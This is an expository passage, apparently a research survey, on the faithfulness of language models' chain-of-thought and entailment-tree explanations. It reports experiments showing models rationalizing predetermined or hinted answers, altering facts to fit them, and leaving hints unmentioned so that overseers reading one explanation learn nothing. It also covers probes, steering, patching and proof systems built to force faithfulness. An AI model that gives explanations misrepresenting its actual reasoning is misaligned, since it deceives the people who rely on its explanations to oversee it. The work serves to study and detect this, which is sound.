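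Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models are more likely to mention a hint if they get more chances. When they sampled 16 explanations per question, one model's chance of mentioning the professor at least once was close to 90%. But a chance of only about 13% per explanation would produce the same result, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.9. At that rate, an overseer who reads one explanation would usually learn nothing about the hint.

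### Opposite questions without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for rationalization in answers to ordinary questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and filtered out ambiguous pairs where the same answer could be right for both.

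When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, with reasoning that correctly compared their hemispheres. When researchers reversed the question, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, often arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

In other cases the model changed a fact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "yes" in all 25 attempts when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 when asked the reverse. It always gave the correct date for *Taal*, but dated the other film before or after it to match its answer. When asked directly for that film's date, it gave inconsistent dates or said it didn't know.

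Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, plus one without instruction training, on 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and lowest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, at 0.04%, or two pairs.

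Rationalization may be more common than these low rates suggest, because the test finds it only when a bias is strong enough to produce a consistent contradiction. A model that rationalized correct answers would pass. Conversely, some contradictions may not be rationalizations. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. This explanation is less plausible for the 18% of unfaithful pairs (the median across eight models) in which the model changed its argument but not its facts.

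The same test would work on entailment trees, and a reviewer would need only the text. The model writes one tree for each question in a pair, and the reviewer compares the leaves. If the two trees give different release dates for the same film, at least one leaf is false. Across many pairs, the pattern of errors may show which answer the leaves were written to support.

The researchers found a related problem in free-form mathematical proofs. One competition question asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried a single example for n = 2, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger n. Its answer, n = 1, was right, but it had not proved it. When the researchers showed the model this step in a separate conversation, it classified it as invalid.

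### Reading the answer from internal activity

A more direct way to look for an early answer is to use a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Cox and colleagues, who could usually predict a model's answer before it wrote any reasoning, built their probes as follows:

1. Give the model 500 questions with two possible answers, and let it reason and answer.
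2. Record the activations at the last token before the reasoning, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:".
3. Average the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", and subtract the average for those it answered "no". The result is a direction, w.
4. On 500 new questions, measure how closely the activations at the colon align with w.
5. Check how well this score predicts the model's eventual answers.

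They measured the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" question gets a higher score than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows averages calculated from the paper's results for five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
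| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 78 | 80 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 86 | 86 |
| Judging statements about sports | 0.910 | 72 | 82 |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows from premises | 0.748 | 69 | 78 |

The prediction was worst on the logic task, the one most similar to writing an entailment tree. Cox and colleagues suggest that on this task the models worked out more of the answer while reasoning.

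Other researchers have found early signs of decisions and biases. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether models would call an external tool, sometimes before the first token of reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to predict how often the model would answer "yes" to each type of comparison. Before any reasoning, the probe explained 67% of the variation on types of question not used in training. That figure is for the best of many layers and positions, so it is probably somewhat too high.

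In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early the final answer could be detected in the long reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point, a probe predicted the final answer from the activations so far, while another language model looked for a stated answer in the text so far. On MMLU exam questions, the probe was accurate long before the text-reading model was. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved gradually.

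They measured the difference as the average gap between how quickly the probe and the reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so it remained substantial even on hard questions. Stopping the reasoning when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the exam questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy, so the text after those points was mostly unnecessary for getting the right answer.

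### Pushing the model towards another answer

A probe only predicts the answer. Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w also affects the answer by steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote. Steering along w changed answers more often than equally large changes in random directions at right angles to w.

In one case, a model was judging whether a sentence about Lionel Messi playing a sport was plausible. After the researchers steered it towards "yes", it justified its new answer by writing that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model gave true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. An entailment tree produced in the same way would have a false leaf or an invalid final step, and a reviewer could catch either error without knowing its cause.

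Esakkiraja and colleagues also used steering to change the model's decision, which worked in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. When the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new one.

Cox and colleagues steered the model while it wrote both its reasoning and its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from pushing it directly towards the word "yes". They also had little success changing the answers of the one model they tested that had been trained to reason at length, although they could predict some of its answers.

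### Why an early answer does not make later steps idle

A probe learns to use anything in the activations that helps predict the final answer, including information the model never uses. In Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles, the answer was more likely to be "true" when there were more rules, so a probe could do well just by detecting the number of rules, even if the model had not yet started to work out the answer.

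On the logic task, Cox and colleagues' probe worked best on Gemma 2 9B, with an AUC of 0.878. That model also gained the most from reasoning, with accuracy rising from 65% to 90%. The model's answers were fairly predictable before it reasoned, but it still needed to reason to get many of them right.

Reasoning can also overturn an answer that was almost perfectly predictable. On anachronisms, the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. Yet when the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a misleading argument, the model changed more than half of its answers. Removing the reasoning changed far fewer answers on most tasks. An early answer can therefore determine the final one when there is no reasoning, but still be changed by reasoning that supports a different answer.

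The early answer may also be a first guess that the model then checks. In *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses a synthetic search task, a probe could predict early in the reasoning, well above chance, whether the final answer would be correct. The predictions generally improved as the reasoning continued. A correct guess followed by a real check would look much like one followed by a rationalization, unless the researcher also tested what happens when the check fails.

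Even if the model chose its answer first, the tree might still describe how it chose. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post hoc. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the two problems tend to occur on different questions. Answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak.

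### Copying a step from another run

Activation patching can test whether a model uses a particular step. The researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another and sees whether the answer changes as predicted.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried this on chains of two to six lookups among invented names. The chains resemble proofs because each step feeds into the next, but they require no logical rules.

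Here is a made-up example. The model reads that Dax's teacher is Wug, that Wug's neighbour is Zib, and that Tov's neighbour is Mip. Asked for the neighbour of Dax's teacher, it writes "Step 1: Wug" and "Step 2: Zib", then answers "Zib". The test has four steps:

1. Change the first fact so that Dax's teacher is Tov, and run the model again. It now writes "Step 1: Tov".
2. Save the activations from one layer at the word "Tov".
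3. Go back to the original facts and reasoning, and put the saved activations in place of those at "Wug".
4. Let the model continue from the end of step 1.

If the model now answers "Mip", it used the content of step 1, even though the text still reads "Wug". If it answers "Zib", it probably didn't need that content. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, switched to the predicted answer.

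| Intervention | Switched to the predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Patch the written step | 76.9 |
| Patch the same activations into a random position | 11.3 |
| Patch the original fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Edit the text of the written step | 88.2 |

The written steps clearly mattered, since patching one had about 93% as much effect as patching the underlying fact (the paper gives 96%, but 76.9 divided by 83 is 0.93). Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing exaggerates how much a model relies on its steps, especially on easy problems. The gap between the two methods was 20 points for two-step chains and 7 points for six-step chains.

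Patching could also understate the reliance. The researchers patched one layer at a time, and their main results are for layer 8, so the model could still read "Wug" from the unchanged earlier layers. Even patching the original fact worked only 83% of the time, which suggests that the method misses some real dependence. The true figure for written steps may therefore be between 77% and 88%.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps as the chains got longer. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68% of cases with two steps but only 30% with six. Some of the drop may come from later mistakes, since a weak model could use the patched step and then get a later lookup wrong. But patching rarely led to an answer that was neither the original nor the predicted one, so mistakes probably don't explain the whole drop.

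A researcher could use the same method on the Charlie tree. One version of the puzzle would have the rule "Kind people are young" and the other "Kind people are round". Both would include a rule that big round people are cold. The researcher would copy the activations for "round" in "Charlie is round" onto "young" in "Charlie is young", then ask the model whether Charlie is quiet or cold. If the answer switched to "cold", that would be good evidence that the model used this intermediate conclusion.

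Patching can also work in the opposite direction, by giving a model the internal results of reasoning it hasn't written. On grade-school maths problems, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a few features (patterns of activation) from runs with reasoning into runs without it. This made the answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

### Corrupted steps in logical proofs

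*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof task, PrOntoQA, which has puzzles about invented creatures with rules such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus". The researchers corrupted one step of a correct proof, for example by changing "every" to "no", and deleted all the steps after it. They measured how this changed the model's confidence in the right answer. This method edits text rather than patching, but they also trained probes on the same models.

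Let m be the gap between the model's internal score for the correct answer and its score for the best alternative. The measure is:

drop = 100 × (m with the intact proof − m with the corrupted proof) / |m with the intact proof|

If m falls from 4 to 1, the drop is 75. If m rises from 4 to 6, the drop is −50. (The paper first divides every m by a constant for each model, to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out.)

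| Model | Drop on PrOntoQA proofs | Drop on GSM8K maths | Probe accuracy on PrOntoQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 96.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −52.5 | 61.5 | 91.7 |

All three models answered at least 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, and probes predicted the final answer from the models' activations during the proof about equally well. Despite these similar results, corrupting the proof greatly reduced one model's confidence, slightly reduced another's and increased the third's. The probe scores are so similar that they may partly reflect how often the answer was "false".

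Ye and colleagues describe Gemma's proofs as post-hoc rationalizations. The negative score is odd evidence for this, because a proof with no influence should score about zero. Gemma's proofs did affect its confidence, but in the wrong direction.

The positive scores are also hard to interpret. The corrupted proof omits the later steps of the intact one, so a model might lose confidence because the proof stops early rather than because a step is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that cutting the proof short mixes different effects. Comparing the corrupted proof with a correct one cut at the same point would help separate them.

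They also conclude that steps stop mattering about 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, but this doesn't hold for most of the proofs. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, the step with the greatest effect on PrOntoQA was the last of 16, so there were no later steps that could have stopped mattering.

### Task difficulty

The same models can appear to ignore their reasoning if allowed to continue writing after an edit. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a model's free-form reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model write the rest. They counted how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

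| Questions | Gemma 2 9B's normal accuracy (%) | Followed the error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

Jia and Mu conclude that reasoning is "decorative" on easy tasks and affects the answer on hard ones. They made different kinds of edits to the maths problems, so they also compared the same kind of edit across tasks. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard may be too high, because human annotators put the rate at 24% in a random sample, compared with 44% from the automatic labels, but the order of the three datasets stayed the same.

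Jia and Mu's conclusion about easy tasks seems too strong. Ye and colleagues tested the same Gemma and Llama models on GSM8K and found that corrupting a step greatly reduced confidence in the answer. Ye and colleagues measured confidence immediately after the corrupted step, whereas Jia and Mu gave the models a chance to repair it. The steps may therefore not have been decorative, since the models could have needed them and repaired the faulty one.

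Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict from Gemma's activations whether it would follow an error. The best probe was right 86% of the time. But steering the model along a direction found by a probe didn't change its behaviour, and combining eight directions made it stop following the error in only 14 of 57 cases. A probe can therefore predict a model's behaviour from its activations without identifying what causes that behaviour.

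### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Probing and patching usually test for something the researcher has already specified. In circuit tracing, a more open-ended method, researchers try to map how features inside a model influence one another and the model's output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, including cases where the model's written reasoning was accurate and cases where it wasn't.

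When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step in its written explanation, taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. Their method captures only part of the model's activity, so they could have missed the calculation.

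The clearest rationalization came when the researchers added a hint. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The researchers could see inside the model that it got the 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When they suppressed the features for this division, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

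The model chose the cosine to fit the answer, even though the written steps derive the answer from the cosine. Editing the text might not reveal this. If a researcher changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well go on to answer 3. That would show that the final answer depended on the written step, but not how the model arrived at that step.

Changing the hint does reveal whether the model is reasoning toward an answer it already has. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning changed to reach them, but in the square root problem it found that the square root of 64 is 8 whatever answer they suggested. A reviewer could test an entailment tree the same way, without access to the model's activations, by suggesting different answers and checking whether the premises and intermediate conclusions change to fit.

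Circuit tracing also shows a model using an intermediate conclusion that it doesn't write down. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". If Claude had written a tree afterwards with "Dallas is in Texas" as a premise, the tree would have been post hoc but at least partly accurate about how Claude reached its answer.

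A model's explanation can also misdescribe how it reached an answer when nobody has suggested one. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path to estimate the size of the total and another to find its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which correctly explains why the answer is 95 but isn't how the model found it.

Tracing a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The Charlie tree alone has 37 words, not counting the question or the list of facts and rules. For now, circuit tracing is practical for investigating a few suspicious trees, but not for checking every tree a system produces.

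## Building systems whose answer is computed from the tree

Finding out whether a finished tree produced its answer takes many runs, or hours of analyzing the model's activations. A designer can avoid some of this work by building a system that has to get its answer from the tree. The usual method is to divide the task among parts and restrict what each part receives. If the part that gives the answer never receives the source facts, it can't work out its own answer from them. Somov and colleagues' external tool and Senatorov and colleagues' executable graphs enforce this for the last step, from structure to answer. Other designs also control how the system builds the tree.

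### Choosing premises and drawing conclusions separately

Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, divided each step of a rule puzzle among three separately trained models:

1. The rule selector receives the statement in question, all the facts and all the rules. It chooses one rule or ends the process.
2. The fact selector receives the statement, the chosen rule and all the facts. It chooses the facts that the rule needs.
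3. The composer receives only the chosen rule and facts. It writes a conclusion, which joins the list of facts for the next round.

When the process ends, a program reads the answer from the list of conclusions, as in ProofWriter's Iterative mode.

For the Charlie puzzle, the rule selector might start with "If someone is blue then they are kind". The fact selector adds "Charlie is blue", and the composer writes "Charlie is kind". Two more rounds give "Charlie is young" and "Charlie is quiet". The composer can't conclude "Charlie is quiet" in the first round because it doesn't have the rule about big and young people.

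ProofWriter's model, by contrast, receives every fact and rule in each round and cites its premises only after writing the conclusion. Sanyal and colleagues object that the model may not have used the premises it cites. They took puzzles that ProofWriter had got wrong, deleted all the irrelevant sentences, and added them back gradually. Given only "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", ProofWriter correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they added "Steve is blue", it concluded that Dave is quiet and still cited the fact about Chris. None of the three sentences mentions Dave. These cases show that a cited premise may not be the source of a conclusion, but because the researchers chose puzzles that ProofWriter had failed, they can't tell us how common the problem is.

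FaiRR's composer never receives the distracting sentences, so it should handle unfamiliar names better. Sanyal and colleagues trained FaiRR and ProofWriter on puzzles of up to three steps, then replaced the names with new ones. FaiRR answered 96.8% of these questions correctly and ProofWriter 89.6%. On three-step questions, FaiRR scored 89.8% and ProofWriter 72.7%.

Other changes made less difference. ProofWriter was slightly ahead with new adjectives instead of new names (97.8% to 96.7%), and FaiRR was slightly ahead with both (95.4% to 94.8%). Oddly, ProofWriter did better with both changes than with new names alone, so unfamiliar vocabulary alone can't explain its trouble with names. These results are evidence that FaiRR is less easily distracted, as expected from its design, but they don't measure faithfulness directly.

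FaiRR also lacks the safeguard of ProofWriter's Iterative mode, which works without the question. Both of FaiRR's selectors receive the statement, so their choices could be biased toward one answer. Having the statement makes FaiRR about 3.5 times faster, since it derives almost nothing irrelevant, but it sometimes stops too soon, which accounted for 80% of the errors in a sample. On three-step questions with the original names, FaiRR was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for ProofWriter.

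Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, applied a similar division to science questions. They turned EntailmentBank into a question-answering test by restoring the multiple-choice options, so the system no longer receives the correct answer as part of its input. Each round has up to four steps:

1. A selection model receives the question and the available sentences. It writes only sentence labels, such as "sent 3", and a program inserts the sentences themselves, so the model can't invent a premise.
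2. An inference model receives only the selected sentences and writes what follows from them.
3. A third model, the halter, receives the question and the new conclusion, and decides whether the conclusion is enough to answer the question. If not, another round begins.
4. If it is enough, the halter receives the conclusion and the options, without the question, and picks the option that matches best.

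One question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The system combines "a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes" with "airports have runways for airplanes" to derive that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. It then adds the fact that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and derives that more runways usually reduce congestion. The halter matches this to the option "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

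Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the system's answers depend on this process by removing the facts the system needs. For science questions, they replaced the facts with ones from another question. For ProofWriter puzzles, they kept the rules and removed the facts, so no valid proof was possible. They compared the system with two models that write a proof and then an answer in one pass, with the question in their input. One was an extended version of EntailmentWriter, the tree-writing model that Dalvi and colleagues trained on EntailmentBank. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

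| System | Science, right facts | Science, wrong facts | Puzzles, facts and rules | Puzzles, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate selection and inference | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Proof, then answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

Creswell and Shanahan say the one-pass models can "cheat". The puzzle results support this for the proof-then-answer model, which did almost as well without the facts. EntailmentWriter scored close to chance with or without them. The science results are weaker evidence than they look, because guessing among four options gives 25%, close to what the one-pass models scored with the wrong facts. The divided system scored lower because it can answer "unknown".

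The rules-only result also shows a weakness in the divided system. The system answered "unknown" to 69.7% of those puzzles and got 29.5% right, so when it gave any other answer, it was right about 97% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, and the puzzles lacked the facts needed for a valid proof. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that a one-pass model might look for a rule whose conclusion matches the question. Their selection model could do the same, because it receives the question, and the inference model could then state the rule's conclusion without the missing fact.

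Dividing the work did not reduce accuracy much. Using a search that keeps the most promising lines of reasoning, the divided system answered 83.2% of the science questions correctly when given exactly the facts it needed, and 72.9% when distractors were added. A version in which one model wrote the whole proof, with the same halter and search, scored 82.9% and 76.2%. But with distractors, that version invented facts in 40% of the problems, while the divided system did so in almost none.

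### Computing a verdict with a fixed procedure

The halter is itself a language model, so it could still bring its own knowledge to the choice of an option. Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021), in *ProoFVer*, use a fixed procedure for the last step instead. Their system checks claims against sentences from Wikipedia, and its proofs are sequences of replacements rather than trees:

1. A language model receives the claim and the evidence. It goes through the claim phrase by phrase and pairs each phrase with one from the evidence.
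2. For each pair, it writes a symbol for how the phrases are related, such as equivalent, mutually exclusive or unrelated.
3. A simple machine with three states (supported, refuted and not enough information) starts at "supported" and reads the symbols in order. Each symbol either leaves the state as it is or changes it, and the final state is the verdict.

Suppose the claim calls a book a short story and the evidence calls it a novel. The names match, so the state stays at "supported". A short story can't be a novel, so the next symbol moves it to "refuted", where it stays.

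Anyone can repeat this calculation by hand, which makes some errors easy to trace. For the claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", the model generated two negation symbols. The second cancelled the first, so the verdict was "supported", although the evidence describes a comedy drama. The design did not obviously reduce accuracy, as ProoFVer was right on 79.5% of the test claims, compared with 79.2% for an ordinary classifier that retrieved evidence the same way.

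Krishna and colleagues also tested whether the proofs help people predict the system's verdicts. Fifteen people who didn't know the procedure judged 60 claims, using either the proof or five evidence sentences. The table shows how often they predicted the verdict correctly.

| System's verdict | With the proof (%) | With the evidence only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.67 | 73.33 |
| Refuted | 86.67 | 70 |
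| Not enough information | 66.67 | 65 |
| All | 81.67 | 69.44 |

The proofs clearly helped with the first two verdicts. However, the researchers had replaced the symbols with phrases such as "Evidence span contradicts the claim span", which nearly state the verdict. Hase and colleagues would call this leakage. The fixed procedure guarantees that the verdict follows from the symbols, so the test mainly measures whether people can work out the procedure from its input. It doesn't show how the model chose the symbols.

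### Comparing proofs of competing answers

FaiRR and ProoFVer build one proof and read the answer from it. A system can also build a proof for each possible answer and choose between them. NILE does this with short explanations instead of proofs.

*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* describes a system of this kind, NLProofS. Its proof writer receives the statement to be proved, because without a target it would generate many valid but irrelevant steps. However, it may then generate unsupported steps that lead to the target. EntailmentWriter did this when it had to prove that the next new moon would occur on June 30. Its premises were that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that each phase recurs after 28 days. It concluded that the next new moon would occur "28 days after June 2". Neither premise mentions June 2, so the model presumably got the date by counting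 back from June 30.

To catch such steps, NLProofS has a separate verifier that receives only the premises and conclusion of one step. The verifier doesn't know what the proof is meant to show, so it has no target to favour. For rule puzzles, the system then chooses an answer as follows:

1. It searches for the best proof of the statement and the best proof of its negation.
2. It gives each step a score from 0 to 1, which is the average of the verifier's score and the proof writer's own confidence.
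3. It scores each proof by its weakest step.
4. A simple classifier receives only the two proof scores and chooses true, false or unknown.

If the steps in the proof that Charlie is quiet score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, the proof scores 0.96, the lowest of the three. The best proof that he isn't quiet might have steps scoring 0.97 and 0.03, so it scores 0.03. The classifier should then answer "true". If both proofs scored close to zero, it should answer "unknown".

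NLProofS answered 99.3% of the questions correctly. Without the verifier's scores, this fell to 67.0%, because a proof writer trained only on valid proofs hasn't learned to give bad ones low scores. Using the verifier's scores alone still gave 99.3%, so the proof writer's confidence was evidently unnecessary. This is reassuring, because that confidence could reflect how likely it rates the statement to be true rather than the quality of the step. The verifier also helps with ordinary English. In samples of 100 steps from EntailmentBank proofs, the researchers judged 77% of NLProofS's steps valid, compared with 43% of EntailmentWriter's.

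### How Entailer chooses an answer

Entailer extends this approach to multiple-choice questions for which nobody supplies the facts. It turns each option into a statement and works backwards, asking a language model for premises that would entail it. The same model then scores its own work. It gives a direct belief from 0 to 1 in each premise, by judging whether the premise is true, and a separate score for whether the premises entail the statement. Tafjord and colleagues discard any step with a score below 0.5. For the steps that remain, the proof score is a product:

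proof score = entailment score × score of premise 1 × score of premise 2 × …

Entailer can also try to prove each premise from further premises. The premise's score is then the higher of the model's direct belief in it and its proof score. If the proof doesn't score higher than the direct belief, Entailer discards the proof and the premise becomes a leaf. For the root, only the proof score counts, even if the model's direct belief is higher. Entailer chooses the option whose root has the highest proof score.

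Here is an example with made-up scores and two options. The question is which of them conducts electricity.

| | A suit of armour | A wooden table |
|---|---|---|
| Direct belief in the option | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Premise 1 | It is made of metal: 0.98 | It is a solid: 0.99 |
| Premise 2 | Metals conduct electricity: 0.99 | Solids conduct electricity: 0.52 |
| Entailment score | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Proof score | 0.94 | 0.46 |

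The model wrote each tree to fit its option, and the tree for the table rationalizes a wrong answer. But Entailer's choice between the options depends on the trees' scores, which lead it to choose the armour when direct belief alone would have led it to choose the table. If a researcher lowered the belief in "Metals conduct electricity" below 0.5, Entailer would discard the winning proof and, unless it found another, switch to the table.

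Indirect evidence suggests that the trees change which answers the system chooses. In the version of Entailer where direct answers competed with proofs, the winner often wasn't the option with the best proof, so the two ways of choosing must often have disagreed. Choosing by proof was about as accurate as answering directly, scoring 75.2% and 75.4% on two datasets, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% for direct answers.

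The people who rated Entailer's proofs also rated each proof's premises. They judged about 90% of the premises correct and only one false, and were unsure about nearly all the rest, such as "Claws are used for cracking open shells". They saw only proofs of correct answers, so we can't tell from their ratings how convincing proofs of wrong answers would be. Entailer is also slow, taking about six minutes per question for trees up to three levels deep.

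*Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes FAME, which also builds a tree for each option but takes the leaves from a collection of science facts. Before choosing a step, it tries out possible continuations to see which lead to a good tree. It answered 67.1% of EntailmentBank's questions correctly, compared with 53.1% for an Entailer model of similar size.

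Three people also checked the trees for 50 questions. They counted a tree as sound if its leaves were true, its steps were valid and its conclusion supported the chosen answer. By this standard, 46% of FAME's trees were sound, compared with 24% of Entailer's and 14% of those from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT nevertheless chose the right answer most often, 92% of the time.

FAME scores each answer option by averaging the quality of its tree with the probability that the model controlling the search gives to declaring the option "proved". An option can therefore win with a worse tree. If option A has a tree score of 0.7 and a "proved" probability of 0.9, and option B has 0.8 and 0.5, A wins by 0.80 to 0.65. The search model receives the option as its target, so its "proved" probability may partly reflect how likely the option sounds. Entailer's rule for the root prevents this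 kind of influence on the choice of answer.

### Questions these systems cannot answer

A system that answers only from a proof can't answer when its method of proof is too weak. FaiRR, for example, can use a rule only after it has proved the rule's conditions. "Kind people are young" and "Charlie is not young" together imply that Charlie isn't kind, but FaiRR can't reach this conclusion because it would first have to prove that Charlie is kind.

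*Towards Generalizable and Faithful Logic Reasoning over Natural Language via Resolution Refutation* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GFaiR, a system that uses proof by contradiction. To test whether Charlie is kind, GFaiR adds "Charlie is kind" to the source and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the statement is false. It also tests the negation the same way, and a contradiction there means the statement is true. As in FaiRR, the model that writes each conclusion receives only the selected sentences, here two at a time.

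Sun and colleagues trained several systems on easy rule puzzles and tested them on easy and hard ones. RoBERTa gives only an answer. IBR, an earlier system, chooses its answer first and then works backwards to build a proof. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly, and the percentage it answered correctly with a valid proof.

| System | Easy, answer | Easy, answer and proof | Hard, answer | Hard, answer and proof |
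|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 98.9 | – | 59.6 | – |
| IBR | 98.9 | 98.1 | 59.6 | 12.1 |
| FaiRR | 99.0 | 98.4 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| NLProofS | 99.3 | 99.2 | 14.3 | 13.8 |
| GFaiR | 98.1 | 98.0 | 68.5 | 67.5 |

Every statement in the hard set is either true or false, so guessing between the two would be right about 50% of the time. FaiRR and NLProofS scored far lower because they often answered "unknown". IBR found about as many valid proofs as FaiRR but gave four times as many right answers, and 47.5% of its responses had a right answer but no valid proof. An overseer who saw only the easy puzzles could not have told these systems apart.

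The low scores of FaiRR and NLProofS are a real drawback, but "unknown" is a safer failure than a right answer with a bad proof, because the user can see that the system has no argument. GFaiR recovers most of the lost coverage and loses about one point on the easy puzzles. It isn't completely strict, because its models make mistakes. It sometimes finds a contradiction both ways, and then chooses an answer based on the number of steps in each proof.

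### How far "faithful by construction" goes

Krishna and colleagues describe ProoFVer as "faithful by construction". This is true of the link between the proof and the verdict. Changing a symbol from "equivalent" to "mutually exclusive" would usually change the verdict, because a fixed procedure computes the verdict from the symbols. But the design doesn't restrict how the model chooses the symbols. The model sees the whole claim and all the evidence, so it could decide that the claim is false and then write symbols that lead to "refuted". This is the chain Q → E → T → A again, with the early answer E hidden inside the proof writer.

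ProoFVer's training may even encourage this, because the model learned from proofs selected to fit a known verdict. Krishna and colleagues had no human-written proofs, so they generated candidates automatically. They knew the correct verdict for each training claim and discarded any candidate whose sequence of symbols led to a different one. In one example, this left two of six candidates.

A selector can likewise choose premises to support a predetermined answer. For rule puzzles, this is mostly harmless. If the source is consistent and every step is strictly valid, no choice of premises can prove a false statement, so selecting premises with a target answer only saves time. The exception is the answer "unknown". Given the statement "Charlie is green", FaiRR's rule selector can end the process immediately, and the system will answer "unknown" with no tree. A user can't tell whether the selector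 found that no rule leads to "green" or guessed.

Selection matters more for science questions, where steps are looser and the available facts may support several options. In the airport example, the selection model could settle on runways at once and pick sentences that mention them. The halter might then choose the right option because it shares the word "runways" with the conclusion, regardless of the argument. Creswell and Shanahan's test with facts from another question can't detect this, since those facts wouldn't mention runways. A better test would replace the selected sentences with others that mention runways but not congestion. If the system still chose the same option, the shared word was probably enough to produce that choice.

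A premise can also nearly restate the answer. One of Entailer's proofs concludes that speaking with a witness is an example of data collection, from the premises that interviewing a witness is an example of data collection and that interviewing a witness requires speaking with them. The first premise is almost the same as the conclusion. If the second premise's score and the entailment score are both close to 1, the proof score is roughly the model's direct belief in the first premise, which is likely to be close to the direct belief in the answer that the root rule excludes.

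Tafjord and colleagues found this problem when they examined 51 questions that Entailer answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly when it used a proof. In about 20% of these errors, a premise nearly repeated the conclusion. They didn't report how common such premises are when the answer is correct and there is less reason to look for them. A designer could reject premises that are too similar to the conclusion, though a well-disguised paraphrase would still pass this check.

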